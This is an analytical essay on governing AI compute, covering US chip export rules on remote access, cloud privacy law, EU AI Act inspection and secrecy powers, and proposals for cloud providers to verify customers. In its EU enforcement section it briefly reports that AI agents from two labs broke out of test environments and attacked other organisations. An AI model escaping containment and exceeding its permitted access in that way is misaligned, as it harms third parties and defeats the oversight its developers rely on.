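President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to notify the Commerce Department of any model they trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also required owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second to report each cluster's location and computing power. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips at 16-bit precision. A cluster's location and computing power reveal little about its customers unless it has only one.

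The order also directed the department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. In January 2024 the department proposed combining these reports with know-your-customer rules, which are identity checks like those a bank makes before it opens an account. The identity checks came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021 about foreign hackers who rented American servers under false names.

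Under the proposal, a provider would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and identified the people who owned it. If the provider learned that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to report the run. The report would have covered the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's precautions for protecting the model's weights. The government would often have learned the dates and size of a training run, which are commercially sensitive, before the run ended, although none of the required information is customer content.

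The proposal had two practical problems. A provider can't tell from its billing records whether a model will be good at cyberattacks, so it would have had to ask the customer or guess from the size of the job. It also can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so Americans would have had to identify themselves too. This lends some support to the objection that such checks conflict with privacy law.

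The department had not issued a final version when Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the basis for the reports on training runs. Trump's 2021 order stayed in place, so a later administration could return to the identity checks without a new order.

### Chips that a company could rent but not buy

The government turned instead to export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods abroad. For years these did not cover renting. The Commerce Department's export office concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In this view, a provider exported nothing when a foreign customer used a computer that stayed where it was.

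As AI chips became more valuable, this left a gap. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or parent in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. But the same company could rent identical chips in Malaysia from someone else. Earlier in the year, the department had dealt with part of the problem in a rule on chip sales to China itself. One condition was that the buyer use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

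The broader rule came on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. The government's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes the following main changes:

- Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to a company based in certain countries, or to one whose ultimate parent is based there. The countries are Macau and those in "Country Group D:5", which are under a US arms embargo and include China.
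- A data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive needs a licence too. One that already had them must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- The licence requirement for serving these customers does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos on a social network.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if certain reports are filed.

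The reports belong to the exemption for American companies in the five countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says those companies file them monthly. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide for clients by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. On either account, the reports are a condition for moving hardware without a licence, and serving a Chinese cloud customer does not trigger them.

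Stan writes that the first part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere. But the government's summary refers to "overseas data centers", which fits export law, where licences apply to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. The November rule therefore mainly concerns cases such as a Chinese company renting chips in Johor, Malaysia. The 2024 proposal would instead have covered the same company renting them from an American provider in Virginia.

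### How many chips the threshold allows

The rule sets the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). Under the export regulations, a chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the number of bits stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed at another precision. An applicant calculates the aggregate by adding up the TPP of every chip, according to the copy of the regulations published by CustomsMobile.

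An H100 in its standard server version performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, leaving aside a shortcut for data with many zeros, which the regulations ignore. So

$$\text{TPP} = 989.5 \times 16 = 15{,}832, \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758.$$

A provider can therefore have up to 757 H100s, or about 95 servers of eight chips each, without exceeding the limit. With NVIDIA's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, a provider reaches the limit at roughly 333 chips.

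This is a low threshold by the standards of frontier AI. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, roughly a tenth of what the AI developer in the earlier three-tenant example used. It would take them more than a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations and more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the level at which Biden's order required a report. The rule will cover many companies that are far from the frontier, which may be deliberate, since the government wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them.

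The threshold measures capacity, regardless of how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company would far exceed it by renting 8,000 H100s for one day (192,000 chip-hours) but stay below it by renting 700 for a year (6.1 million chip-hours). Capacity is a cruder measure than work done, but it is better for privacy because a provider can read it off the contract instead of metering each tenant's use.

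Tenants could try to stay under the limit by spreading their rented chips across several sites. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, and Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten sites with 750 chips each would stay under the limit if they worked separately. This setup would be poor for training one large model but would work well for answering users' questions, since each site can run its own copy of the model. Splitting the work between several providers would also hide the total.

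### What a provider has to find out about its customers

The rule requires data centre operators to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which means finding out whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls them, directly or through other companies. This might take an afternoon for a publicly traded customer, but for a private one the operator may have to trace a chain of holding companies and ask for documents that the customer has shown only to its bank.

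The rule is harder to follow with resellers because it covers indirect access to compute. A provider that rents 2,000 chips to a reseller has to consider who the reseller's customers are. The obvious way to find out is to ask for the reseller's client list, but that list is a trade secret, and the provider may be competing with the reseller for the same clients.

The checks also have to continue after the contract is signed. A start-up in Singapore with no Chinese connection might rent 1,000 H100s and then accept a takeover offer from a company in Shenzhen. From that point its provider would need a licence, so the provider has a reason to keep checking who owns its larger customers.

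How thoroughly a provider must check its customers depends on how the export regulations define "knowledge". The definition includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer when somebody ignores facts they had or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider that never asks who owns its largest tenant can't safely claim ignorance. But the definition doesn't require providers to search customers' files, and a provider with none of the usual warning signs, such as payments from an unrelated company, has a decent defence.

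Suppose the data centre with the AI developer, the hospital and the invoice start-up were in Malaysia, and the developer's parent company were in Beijing. The developer's 8,000 H100s would total about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the threshold. The provider would have to apply for a licence, and would almost certainly have to disclose who the developer was and how much capacity it rented. The hospital's eight servers would total about one million TPP. The provider might still ask who owned the hospital, because smaller customers could belong to the same group, but it would have no reason to report the hospital to the US government.

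The dispute over whether the developer had trained one model or three would be irrelevant, because the licence requirement is the same either way.

Export law already requires companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years and produce them when officials ask. Officials also visit foreign sites, where they read serial numbers and count machines to check that the chips are at the licensed location. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the Commerce Department from releasing licence applications to the public unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest, though congressional committees can still ask for them. A tenant whose provider applies for a licence is therefore reasonably well protected from its competitors, but the protection doesn't extend to the ownership documents in the provider's own files, because it covers only information that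 reaches the government.

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the compute for customers from the listed countries separate from the compute for everyone else. The firm is concerned with how capacity adds up across sites, but separation would also help co-tenants. If officials came to count the machines, or later to do something more intrusive, a hospital's servers, for example, would be in another part of the building and on another network.

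### The exception that depends on the workload

Most of the licence test requires only a contract, a company register and some arithmetic, but the exception for recommender systems depends on what the chips are being used for. ByteDance, for example, is based in Beijing, runs some of the world's most heavily used recommender systems and also develops large language models. A provider renting chips to ByteDance might need a licence for some servers but not others.

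It could ask the tenant to declare what each group was for, but the declaration would be hard to check. Recommender systems need training too, so proof that a cluster was training something would not show what the cluster was for. A tenant could also switch a cluster from one use to the other overnight without changing its contract. Somebody would have to look at the software to be sure.

A provider has two easier options. It can accept a written promise and rely on the knowledge standard, hoping that nothing it notices later casts doubt on the promise. Or it can ignore the exception and apply for a licence for everything, which gives the tenant more privacy about its software but involves a wait and a possible refusal. Tenants who badly want the exception may well offer to let someone inspect their systems, though the inspection would then be only nominally voluntary.

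Export licences could also bring tenants' workloads under the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, and licences often carry conditions. Officials could make a licence depend on regular reports about a tenant's jobs, as the January rule made sales to China depend on the buyer's identity checks. Such a condition would apply to one data centre and might never become public, so tenants elsewhere would not know what the government had asked for.

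The November rule formally scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government never enforced. It also scrapped that rule's export classification for model weights, which removed one reason to monitor cloud tenants. Enforcing controls on weights would have required finding out which models a tenant had and where it sent them. Chips, by contrast, are large, numbered objects that officials can count without learning anything about a model.

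### The security case and its weak points

The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to prevent certain uses of advanced AI models, including the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". The government argues that a ban on selling chips to Chinese companies is nearly pointless if the same companies can rent the same chips across a border. Only providers reliably know who their tenants are. A tenant that wants to hide its ownership won't disclose it, and an intelligence agency may not find out until the training run is over.

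This is a good argument for making providers identify large customers, but a weaker one for any particular threshold. At 758 H100s, the rule will affect carmakers and drug companies as well as AI laboratories. Officials don't see the workloads, so they can't exempt a harmless one unless the tenant proves it is harmless. As the recommender exception shows, that proof can soon require inspecting software. The November rule is mostly a blunt one that reveals little about tenants, and a more precise rule would reveal more.

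The rule's origins have also drawn criticism. The export office announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects comments to focus on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

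The government asks companies that comment to send two versions of any submission containing confidential business information, one complete and one for the public. It publishes any electronic file that isn't labelled as one or the other. It recommends scanning a printout of the public version, because blacked-out text in a digital file is sometimes still readable.

### What providers may tell the government

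Export law can require a foreign data centre to disclose its customers in order to get chips. Inside the United States, by contrast, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that store or process data for the public may reveal about their customers. It does not stop a provider from reading a customer's files. Microsoft refused to open the Israeli defence ministry's data because of its own commitments, and the Act would have mattered only if Microsoft had wanted to disclose something.

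Congress wrote the Act when companies were sending their payrolls to outside firms for processing, and some of its wording suits AI well. A provider may not disclose the contents of material a customer sends it to store or process, or of anything "created by means of computer processing" of that material. This seems to cover model weights, because training computes them from data the customer uploaded. But most cases under the Act have been about email and messages, so a developer couldn't be certain that a court would agree.

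The Act protects processed data from disclosure only where the provider has no authority to access the contents for any purpose beyond storing and processing them. If a law or a contract gave providers a general right to inspect workloads for safety, tenants might also lose this protection. A monitoring law would need to preserve it expressly.

The Act treats records about a customer differently from contents. A provider may give these records to almost anyone except a US government body. For example, it could sell records of a tenant's chip-hours to a market researcher if its contract allowed, but it could not volunteer them to the Commerce Department. US authorities that want information must use the following procedures, although separate powers apply in foreign-intelligence investigations.

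| Information | What the authority usually needs |
|---|---|
| Name, address, means of payment, dates and types of service, session times | A subpoena, which an agency can often issue without a judge |
| Other records about the account, probably including telemetry and detailed chip use | A court order, based on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation |
| Contents, such as code, data and probably weights | A warrant |

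The Act itself allows investigators to obtain contents with an order weaker than a warrant in some situations. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution protects stored email, and investigators have generally obtained warrants since then. The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that orders under the Act also cover data an American provider keeps abroad.

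An AI regulator would most like to see chip use over time (the second row), but the court order for that data requires a criminal investigation. A regulator making routine checks on law-abiding developers doesn't have one. The 2024 proposal would have faced the same restriction, since an agency can't override an act of Congress with a regulation. Providers could have used their contracts to get foreign customers' consent to the reports, as the Act allows, or Congress could have passed a reporting law.

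Even with such a law, the government could not demand to see customer records whenever it liked. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on the spot. The hotels still had to keep the registers, but the Court held that an owner must have a chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker without being punished for it. A compute provider that keeps a register of large tenants would have a strong claim to the same chance.

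Under the Act, an authority can tell a provider to keep existing records for 90 days while it applies for an order, and can renew the request for another 90. The provider doesn't disclose anything in the meantime. The government reimburses the cost of finding, copying and handing over information, but the Act has no provision for the cost of storing it. This hardly matters for a few account records, but for the disks of a cluster with thousands of chips, it would leave the provider arguing with the government about the bill, as Carpathia did in the Megaupload case.

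### Voluntary reports

The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. The Stored Communications Act currently restricts such reports. A provider may notice that a tenant has given a false address, pays through an unrelated company and uses far more chips than its stated business could need, but it can tell the government only if an exception applies, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life or the need to protect the provider's own property. If it closes the account without reporting the tenant, the tenant can open another one with a provider that doesn't know about these warning signs.

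Another exception lets a provider give the police contents that appear to concern a crime, provided it came across them inadvertently. That would cover a technician who saw signs of a crime while repairing a server, but it would be hard to apply to a provider that scanned its tenants' files for such signs.

Voluntary reporting is less predictable for tenants than the threshold in the November rule, which lets a company work out in advance whether its provider will need a licence to serve it. A tenant can't know beforehand whether an employee of its provider will find it suspicious, and it may never learn that one did. A provider that competes with its tenant, as SpaceXAI does with Anthropic, could also report a rival.

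The rules for banks show how a duty to report can lead to over-reporting. US law requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits when they do, so a cautious bank reports whenever it is in doubt. The Treasury received about 4.6 million such reports from banks and other firms in the 2023 fiscal year, and most of the people named in them have presumably done nothing wrong. A cloud provider with legal immunity and no duty to report would have less reason than a bank to over-report, but it could also report nothing, and might do so to keep a valuable customer it had doubts about.

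Congress addressed a similar problem in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies share signs of a cyberattack with the government despite other privacy laws. Companies first had to remove personal information that they knew was not directly related to the threat. A cloud provider reporting on one customer of a shared server would likewise need to remove information about the other customers, whose names and traffic can appear in the same logs.

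## The EU AI Act: the power to open a model and the duty to keep it secret

The American rules depend on who rents AI chips and how many, while the European Union's AI Act lets officials examine the models trained on those chips. The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It has special rules for "general-purpose" models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Developers must document these models, and if a model poses a "systemic risk" they must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

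The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Act calls a model's developer its "provider", a term that is easy to confuse with "compute provider".

### What the Commission can demand

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires developers to keep, and for any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. In the earlier example of a shared data centre, the Commission could ask the AI developer for its training logs and whether its 8,000 chips had trained one model or three.

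*Article 92* of the Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can do this to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API (the interface customers' software uses to reach the model) or by other technical means, including source code.

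The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Officials can get as much access as the developer's own employees have. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers might need only the API, which leaves the weights and code with the developer.

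The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This stops the developer from learning the test questions and training its model to pass. But if the weights later leaked, the developer would have less evidence of who had copied them.

*Article 101* of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% cap applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The European Commission can fine developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, ignore a request, give misleading information or refuse access. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

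### The powers in use

Before these powers took effect, the Commission had to negotiate for access to models. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported in May that officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask Anthropic to make its Mythos model available to the EU.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after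 release. It had also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The replies on security are themselves sensitive, because they could show a thief how each company guards its weights.

In the autumn the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. The questions covered the number of incidents, the effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January. There is no public sign that the AI Office has carried out an evaluation under Article 92.

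Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the incidents also raised doubts about whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Act exempts research, though Stanciuc reports the view that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have little power over a large training run until the developer puts the model on the market.

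### The duty of secrecy

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* gives the text of the confidentiality duty. It binds the Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify AI products and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts. They must protect intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights, but weights that a developer keeps secret would almost certainly count as a trade secret. The duty also covers details of investigations, information that affects national security and classified material.

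Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their task. They must protect it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. The article sets no technical standard, so the same requirement applies to a short compliance report and to model weights that cost hundreds of millions of euros to produce.

The duty has several exceptions:

- Authorities can exchange information and issue warnings across borders. Where disclosure could endanger security in cases about police, border or asylum systems, they must first consult whoever supplied the information.
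- Duties to provide information under member states' criminal law still apply, so a secret could reach a prosecutor.
- The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality.
- EU trade-secrets law protects some disclosures in the public interest, such as a whistleblower's report of wrongdoing.

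A developer facing a fine also has a right to see the evidence against it, some of which may come from other companies. Under the European Commission's rules, only named outside lawyers and experts may normally see unredacted documents, and they can't share the contents with the developer. The Commission can ask a company that supplied documents to mark its secrets. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

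### Asking the developer or the cloud company

Articles 91 and 92 apply to the developer, and give the Commission no power to question a cloud company merely because it hosts the developer's model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the rules on general-purpose models cover companies that place such models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer can place a model on the market through a cloud service, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains, but that doesn't make the host the model's developer. IONOS, a German cloud company, likewise says that the duties attached to each model it offers belong to whoever developed it.

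Some cloud companies, such as Google, also develop models. The Commission can question Google about its own models, but not about a model that a customer trained on Google's chips.

| | Request to the developer | Request to the cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Must it answer? | Yes, or risk a fine | Not under Articles 91 and 92 |
| What could it reveal? | The model's purpose, training data, tests and weights | Chips rented, dates and probably total compute |
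| Main weakness | The developer may lie or leave things out | The host may not know what the tenant was doing |
| Risk to co-tenants | Almost none | Some, if the records mix several customers |

This arrangement is good for co-tenants, because the Commission doesn't need to contact them or look at their accounts. But it leaves the Commission without an independent way to check a developer's figures. Uuk reports that campaign groups and researchers have asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute use. A cloud company could volunteer its records, but its contract with the tenant and data protection law might not allow it.

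The Commission's power to seek access to hosting infrastructure doesn't fill this gap, because it too applies to the developer. A developer can let officials into the servers it rents, but it usually can't open the cloud company's network controls or shared storage. The evaluation rules don't say how to separate other tenants' data. If officials came across a hospital's files, Article 78 would require them to keep the files secret, but the rules don't require an independent screener to remove such files before officials see them, a safeguard the American judge Alex Kozinski recommended for digital searches.

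The July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the AI Office inspect companies that run certain AI systems. These are mainly companies that build a product on their own general-purpose model, and very large online platforms and search engines. Inspectors can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy data, seal rooms and order the company to keep evidence, though national law may require a judge's permission to enter. If Google were under investigation for its own chatbot, its premises could include data centres that also serve cloud customers. The regulation is less clear about companies that rent space in someone else's building.

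### American orders for data in Europe

European tenants also have to consider American investigators, because the largest cloud companies are American. The CLOUD Act extends US orders to data stored abroad if it is in a provider's "possession, custody, or control". Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland.

EU law restricts compliance with such orders in two ways. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, a foreign court's order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company may still find another legal ground for the transfer, but the order alone isn't enough. The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

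The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025 and covers non-personal data, which could include a model's weights. It requires cloud companies to take technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU law. If no treaty applies, they may still comply with a foreign order when that country's legal system requires orders to be specific and proportionate, and lets a court hear objections and consider interests that EU law protects. Many American warrants could arguably meet these conditions, in which case the Data Act would not stop cloud companies from complying.

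### A German hospital on an American-owned cloud

Suppose a hospital in Cologne keeps its patients' scans in a Frankfurt data centre that belongs to a US cloud company's German subsidiary. German law restricts where health data in the cloud may be located and requires a security audit, but it doesn't require the cloud company to have European owners.

Prosecutors in Virginia suspect a former patient of insurance fraud and want the patient's medical file. They could ask the German authorities for help under a treaty. German courts would then apply German law, which generally protects a suspect's medical records from seizure. Instead, the prosecutors serve a warrant on the American parent company. If the parent can retrieve the file from Frankfurt, the CLOUD Act requires it to do so.

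If the company hands over the file, it could breach the GDPR and may also commit a crime, because Germany's rules on medical secrecy extend to a hospital's service providers. If it refuses, an American court could hold it in contempt. The CLOUD Act has a procedure for objecting to an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 and had not concluded it by 2025. The company can still ask the judge to respect German law, but the judge doesn't have to agree.

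The hospital may not find out, because an American court can forbid the cloud company to tell it. The Data Act's duty to warn customers also has an exception for law enforcement. Other patients could be exposed too, because the company doesn't know how the hospital organises its database and might hand over all of it to be sure of including one file.

If the hospital had encrypted the scans and kept the only key in Cologne, the company could hand over only unreadable data. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they store. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft began letting customers keep their master key on their own hardware. Microsoft is also introducing a tool that lets a European partner oversee its engineers' remote access, and another that keeps tamper-evident records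 of that access. Those tools would help a customer detect or control snooping, but they would not by themselves stop a company from obeying a court order.

Encrypting stored scans does not normally protect them during analysis in the cloud, because the software needs a readable copy in memory. To protect them at that stage, the hospital would also have to use confidential computing or run the analysis on its own machines. In either case, the cloud company would still have the hospital's bills and log-in records.

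### Promising secrecy or withholding the data

Cloud companies can't promise to override a court. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the head of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He added that no such transfer had happened. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) describes a buyer's guide that graded seven large cloud companies and found that none had an answer to the CLOUD Act.

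The Commission's own promise is stronger, because the Commission makes the rules for its staff and has no American parent company. EU officials must keep professional secrets even after they leave their jobs, and a company can sue the EU for damage caused by a leak. But the company would have to prove where the leak came from and what the leak had cost.

Confidentiality rules also don't stop hackers. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their vaccine. The agency was legally bound to protect the documents, but some of them appeared online a few weeks later. An AI Office that held copies of several developers' weights would be a far more valuable target.

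Withholding data prevents these leaks, but it can also prevent an investigation, because the AI Office can't look for a hidden fault in a model's weights without examining them. The practical compromise for a developer under evaluation is to let officials work on the developer's own machines and take away only their results. The evaluation rules allow this because they provide for access to the weights and don't require a copy. The developer could also argue that a copy isn't "strictly necessary" under Article 78. But the Commission decides first, and a developer that challenges its decision in the EU's courts must normally comply while the case continues.

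The Cologne hospital doesn't face this choice when the AI Office investigates another tenant, because its scans are no use to the investigation. Withholding them from officials protects the patients better than Article 78 can, without hindering the investigation.

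## The proposal to make cloud companies a checkpoint for AI regulation

The AI Act gives the Commission no general power to question a cloud company about a customer's model. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (March 2024), Heim and colleagues proposed closing gaps of this kind by having compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. A regulator could then work through a small number of providers, which already know how many chips each customer rents.

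In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested bank-style identity checks for large compute customers. The 2024 paper, which they co-wrote with others, went further and claimed that a provider can use non-confidential information to work out what kind of job a customer is running and how large it is. If this is right, a regulator could check much of what developers report without anyone opening their files.

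### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues want providers to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers say and enforce the rules. Securing AI systems means protecting a developer's weights, code and data from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, update the software built into their hardware and keep customers' networks apart. Heim and colleagues think these measures will stop opportunistic thieves if the customer is careful too, but almost certainly won't stop hackers working for a state. They suggest stricter legal standards for providers whose hardware could train a frontier model. Customers have little to fear from the security role, since it doesn't require the provider to tell anyone about them.

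Record keeping means storing information about who used how much compute. The government would often need an existing legal power, such as a warrant, to see these records, although the law might require providers to report the largest training runs without being asked. Some uses, such as planning a national computing centre, need only anonymous totals. Finding out who built an AI system that has caused harm requires named records, and the provider has to keep them long enough for someone to notice the harm.

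Verifying takes more work, because the provider compares the customer's claims with what the hardware did. It might check that a customer who claims to be running a model for users isn't training one. To enforce the rules, a provider could refuse to rent out a large cluster (a group of linked servers) until the developer proves that it has notified the government. It could also slow down or stop a job during an investigation.

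Providers can already close accounts, but they can't block one model without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider trying to stop one dangerous model might therefore have to cut off the whole account, including harmless models that other businesses depend on. Under the proposal, such powers should come with a way to appeal.

### Five levels of data

Heim and colleagues sort the data that a provider could use into five levels. A "node" is a single server.

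| Level | Does the provider already hold it? | What it can prove | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: names, addresses, payment details, log-in locations | Yes | Who is renting, if the documents are genuine | The customer's owners and staff, and where they work |
| Billing: number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done | The size and dates of a training run |
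| Cluster: power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Which servers work together, and probably on what kind of job | Crashes and restarts, and how the developer spreads a model across chips |
| Node: activity of each chip and its memory | At some providers | A closer count of operations, and better evidence of training | How efficiently the developer's code runs, and possibly details of its data |
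| Workload: code, data, training settings | No | What data the developer used and which tests it ran | Nearly everything the developer wants to keep secret |

Customers can falsify some of this information more easily than the rest. They can give a false name or address, but they can hardly change the number of chip-hours on a bill. They can disguise power draw and network traffic by making a job run differently, but this wastes computing time, which may be too expensive on a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

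The node level is the hardest to assess because reading a chip's activity usually requires software on the server. According to the paper, these readings are difficult to collect on the bare-metal servers that frontier developers often rent. Providers may therefore have the least information about these developers, the customers of most interest to regulators. They can still measure power and network traffic from outside the server.

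According to the paper's own footnote about node-level readings, analysing some metadata "could risk exposing details of the customer's data", which weakens the claim that the information isn't confidential. Billing data contains none of the customer's files but does reveal commercial secrets. Both kinds of data are safer to share than model weights, but a customer would reasonably want legal protection for both.

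### Counting a customer's operations

Compute accounting is the attempt to estimate how many operations a customer has used. A provider can work from the bill, which gives the chips available and the hours, or from measurements of what the chips did. The sum is the one used earlier for the AI developer with 8,000 chips:

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}.$$

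Utilisation, the share of peak speed actually used, stays well below 100% in large training runs, partly because chips wait for data from one another.

Heim and colleagues apply this to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. They say a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 34% utilisation, but they don't state the peak speed they assumed. Rearranging the sum gives

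$$\frac{10^{26}}{60{,}000 \times 0.34 \times 7.776 \times 10^{6}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{14},$$

or about 630 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is too low for the standard server version of the H100, which has a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With that figure, the number of chips is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.34 \times 7.776 \times 10^{6}} \approx 38{,}000.$$

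The discrepancy may be due to an extra allowance for idle time, or to a mistake. Other analysts use different speeds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats 5,000 H100s as equivalent to 3.77 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. That is about 754 trillion per chip, close to the rating of a slower version of the H100. At that speed, the answer would be about 50,000 chips.

The discrepancy matters if a regulator turns the threshold into a number of chips. At the standard peak speed, 60,000 H100s would perform almost 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. A rule that covered only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss a customer with 40,000, who would also cross the threshold.

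How many chips a developer needs also depends on the number format. The H100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 8-bit at the same utilisation would need only about 19,000 chips. A bill doesn't show which format the customer used. Counters inside the chip can, but Heim and colleagues say providers don't usually collect such detailed readings on individual customers.

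Billing records are more useful for ruling customers out. Even at 100% utilisation, it would take about 13,000 H100s to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days using 16-bit numbers, or 6,500 using 8-bit numbers. A provider could therefore rule out any customer with fewer than 6,500 chips without looking at telemetry. In the earlier example of a shared data centre, this would rule out the hospital and the start-up. The AI developer, with 8,000 chips, could be ruled out only if it had trained using 16-bit numbers.

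### Checking what a customer declares

Heim and colleagues also describe how a provider could check what a customer says it is doing:

1. The provider lists the hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed.
2. It collects readings from known jobs, real or simulated, on each set-up.
3. It uses these readings to set limits that separate one kind of job from another, or to train a program (a classifier) that does so.
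4. It checks the identity of each customer who uses or requests one of these set-ups, asks what the customer will use it for, and compares the answer with an automated classification of the job. It follows up on unclear cases.

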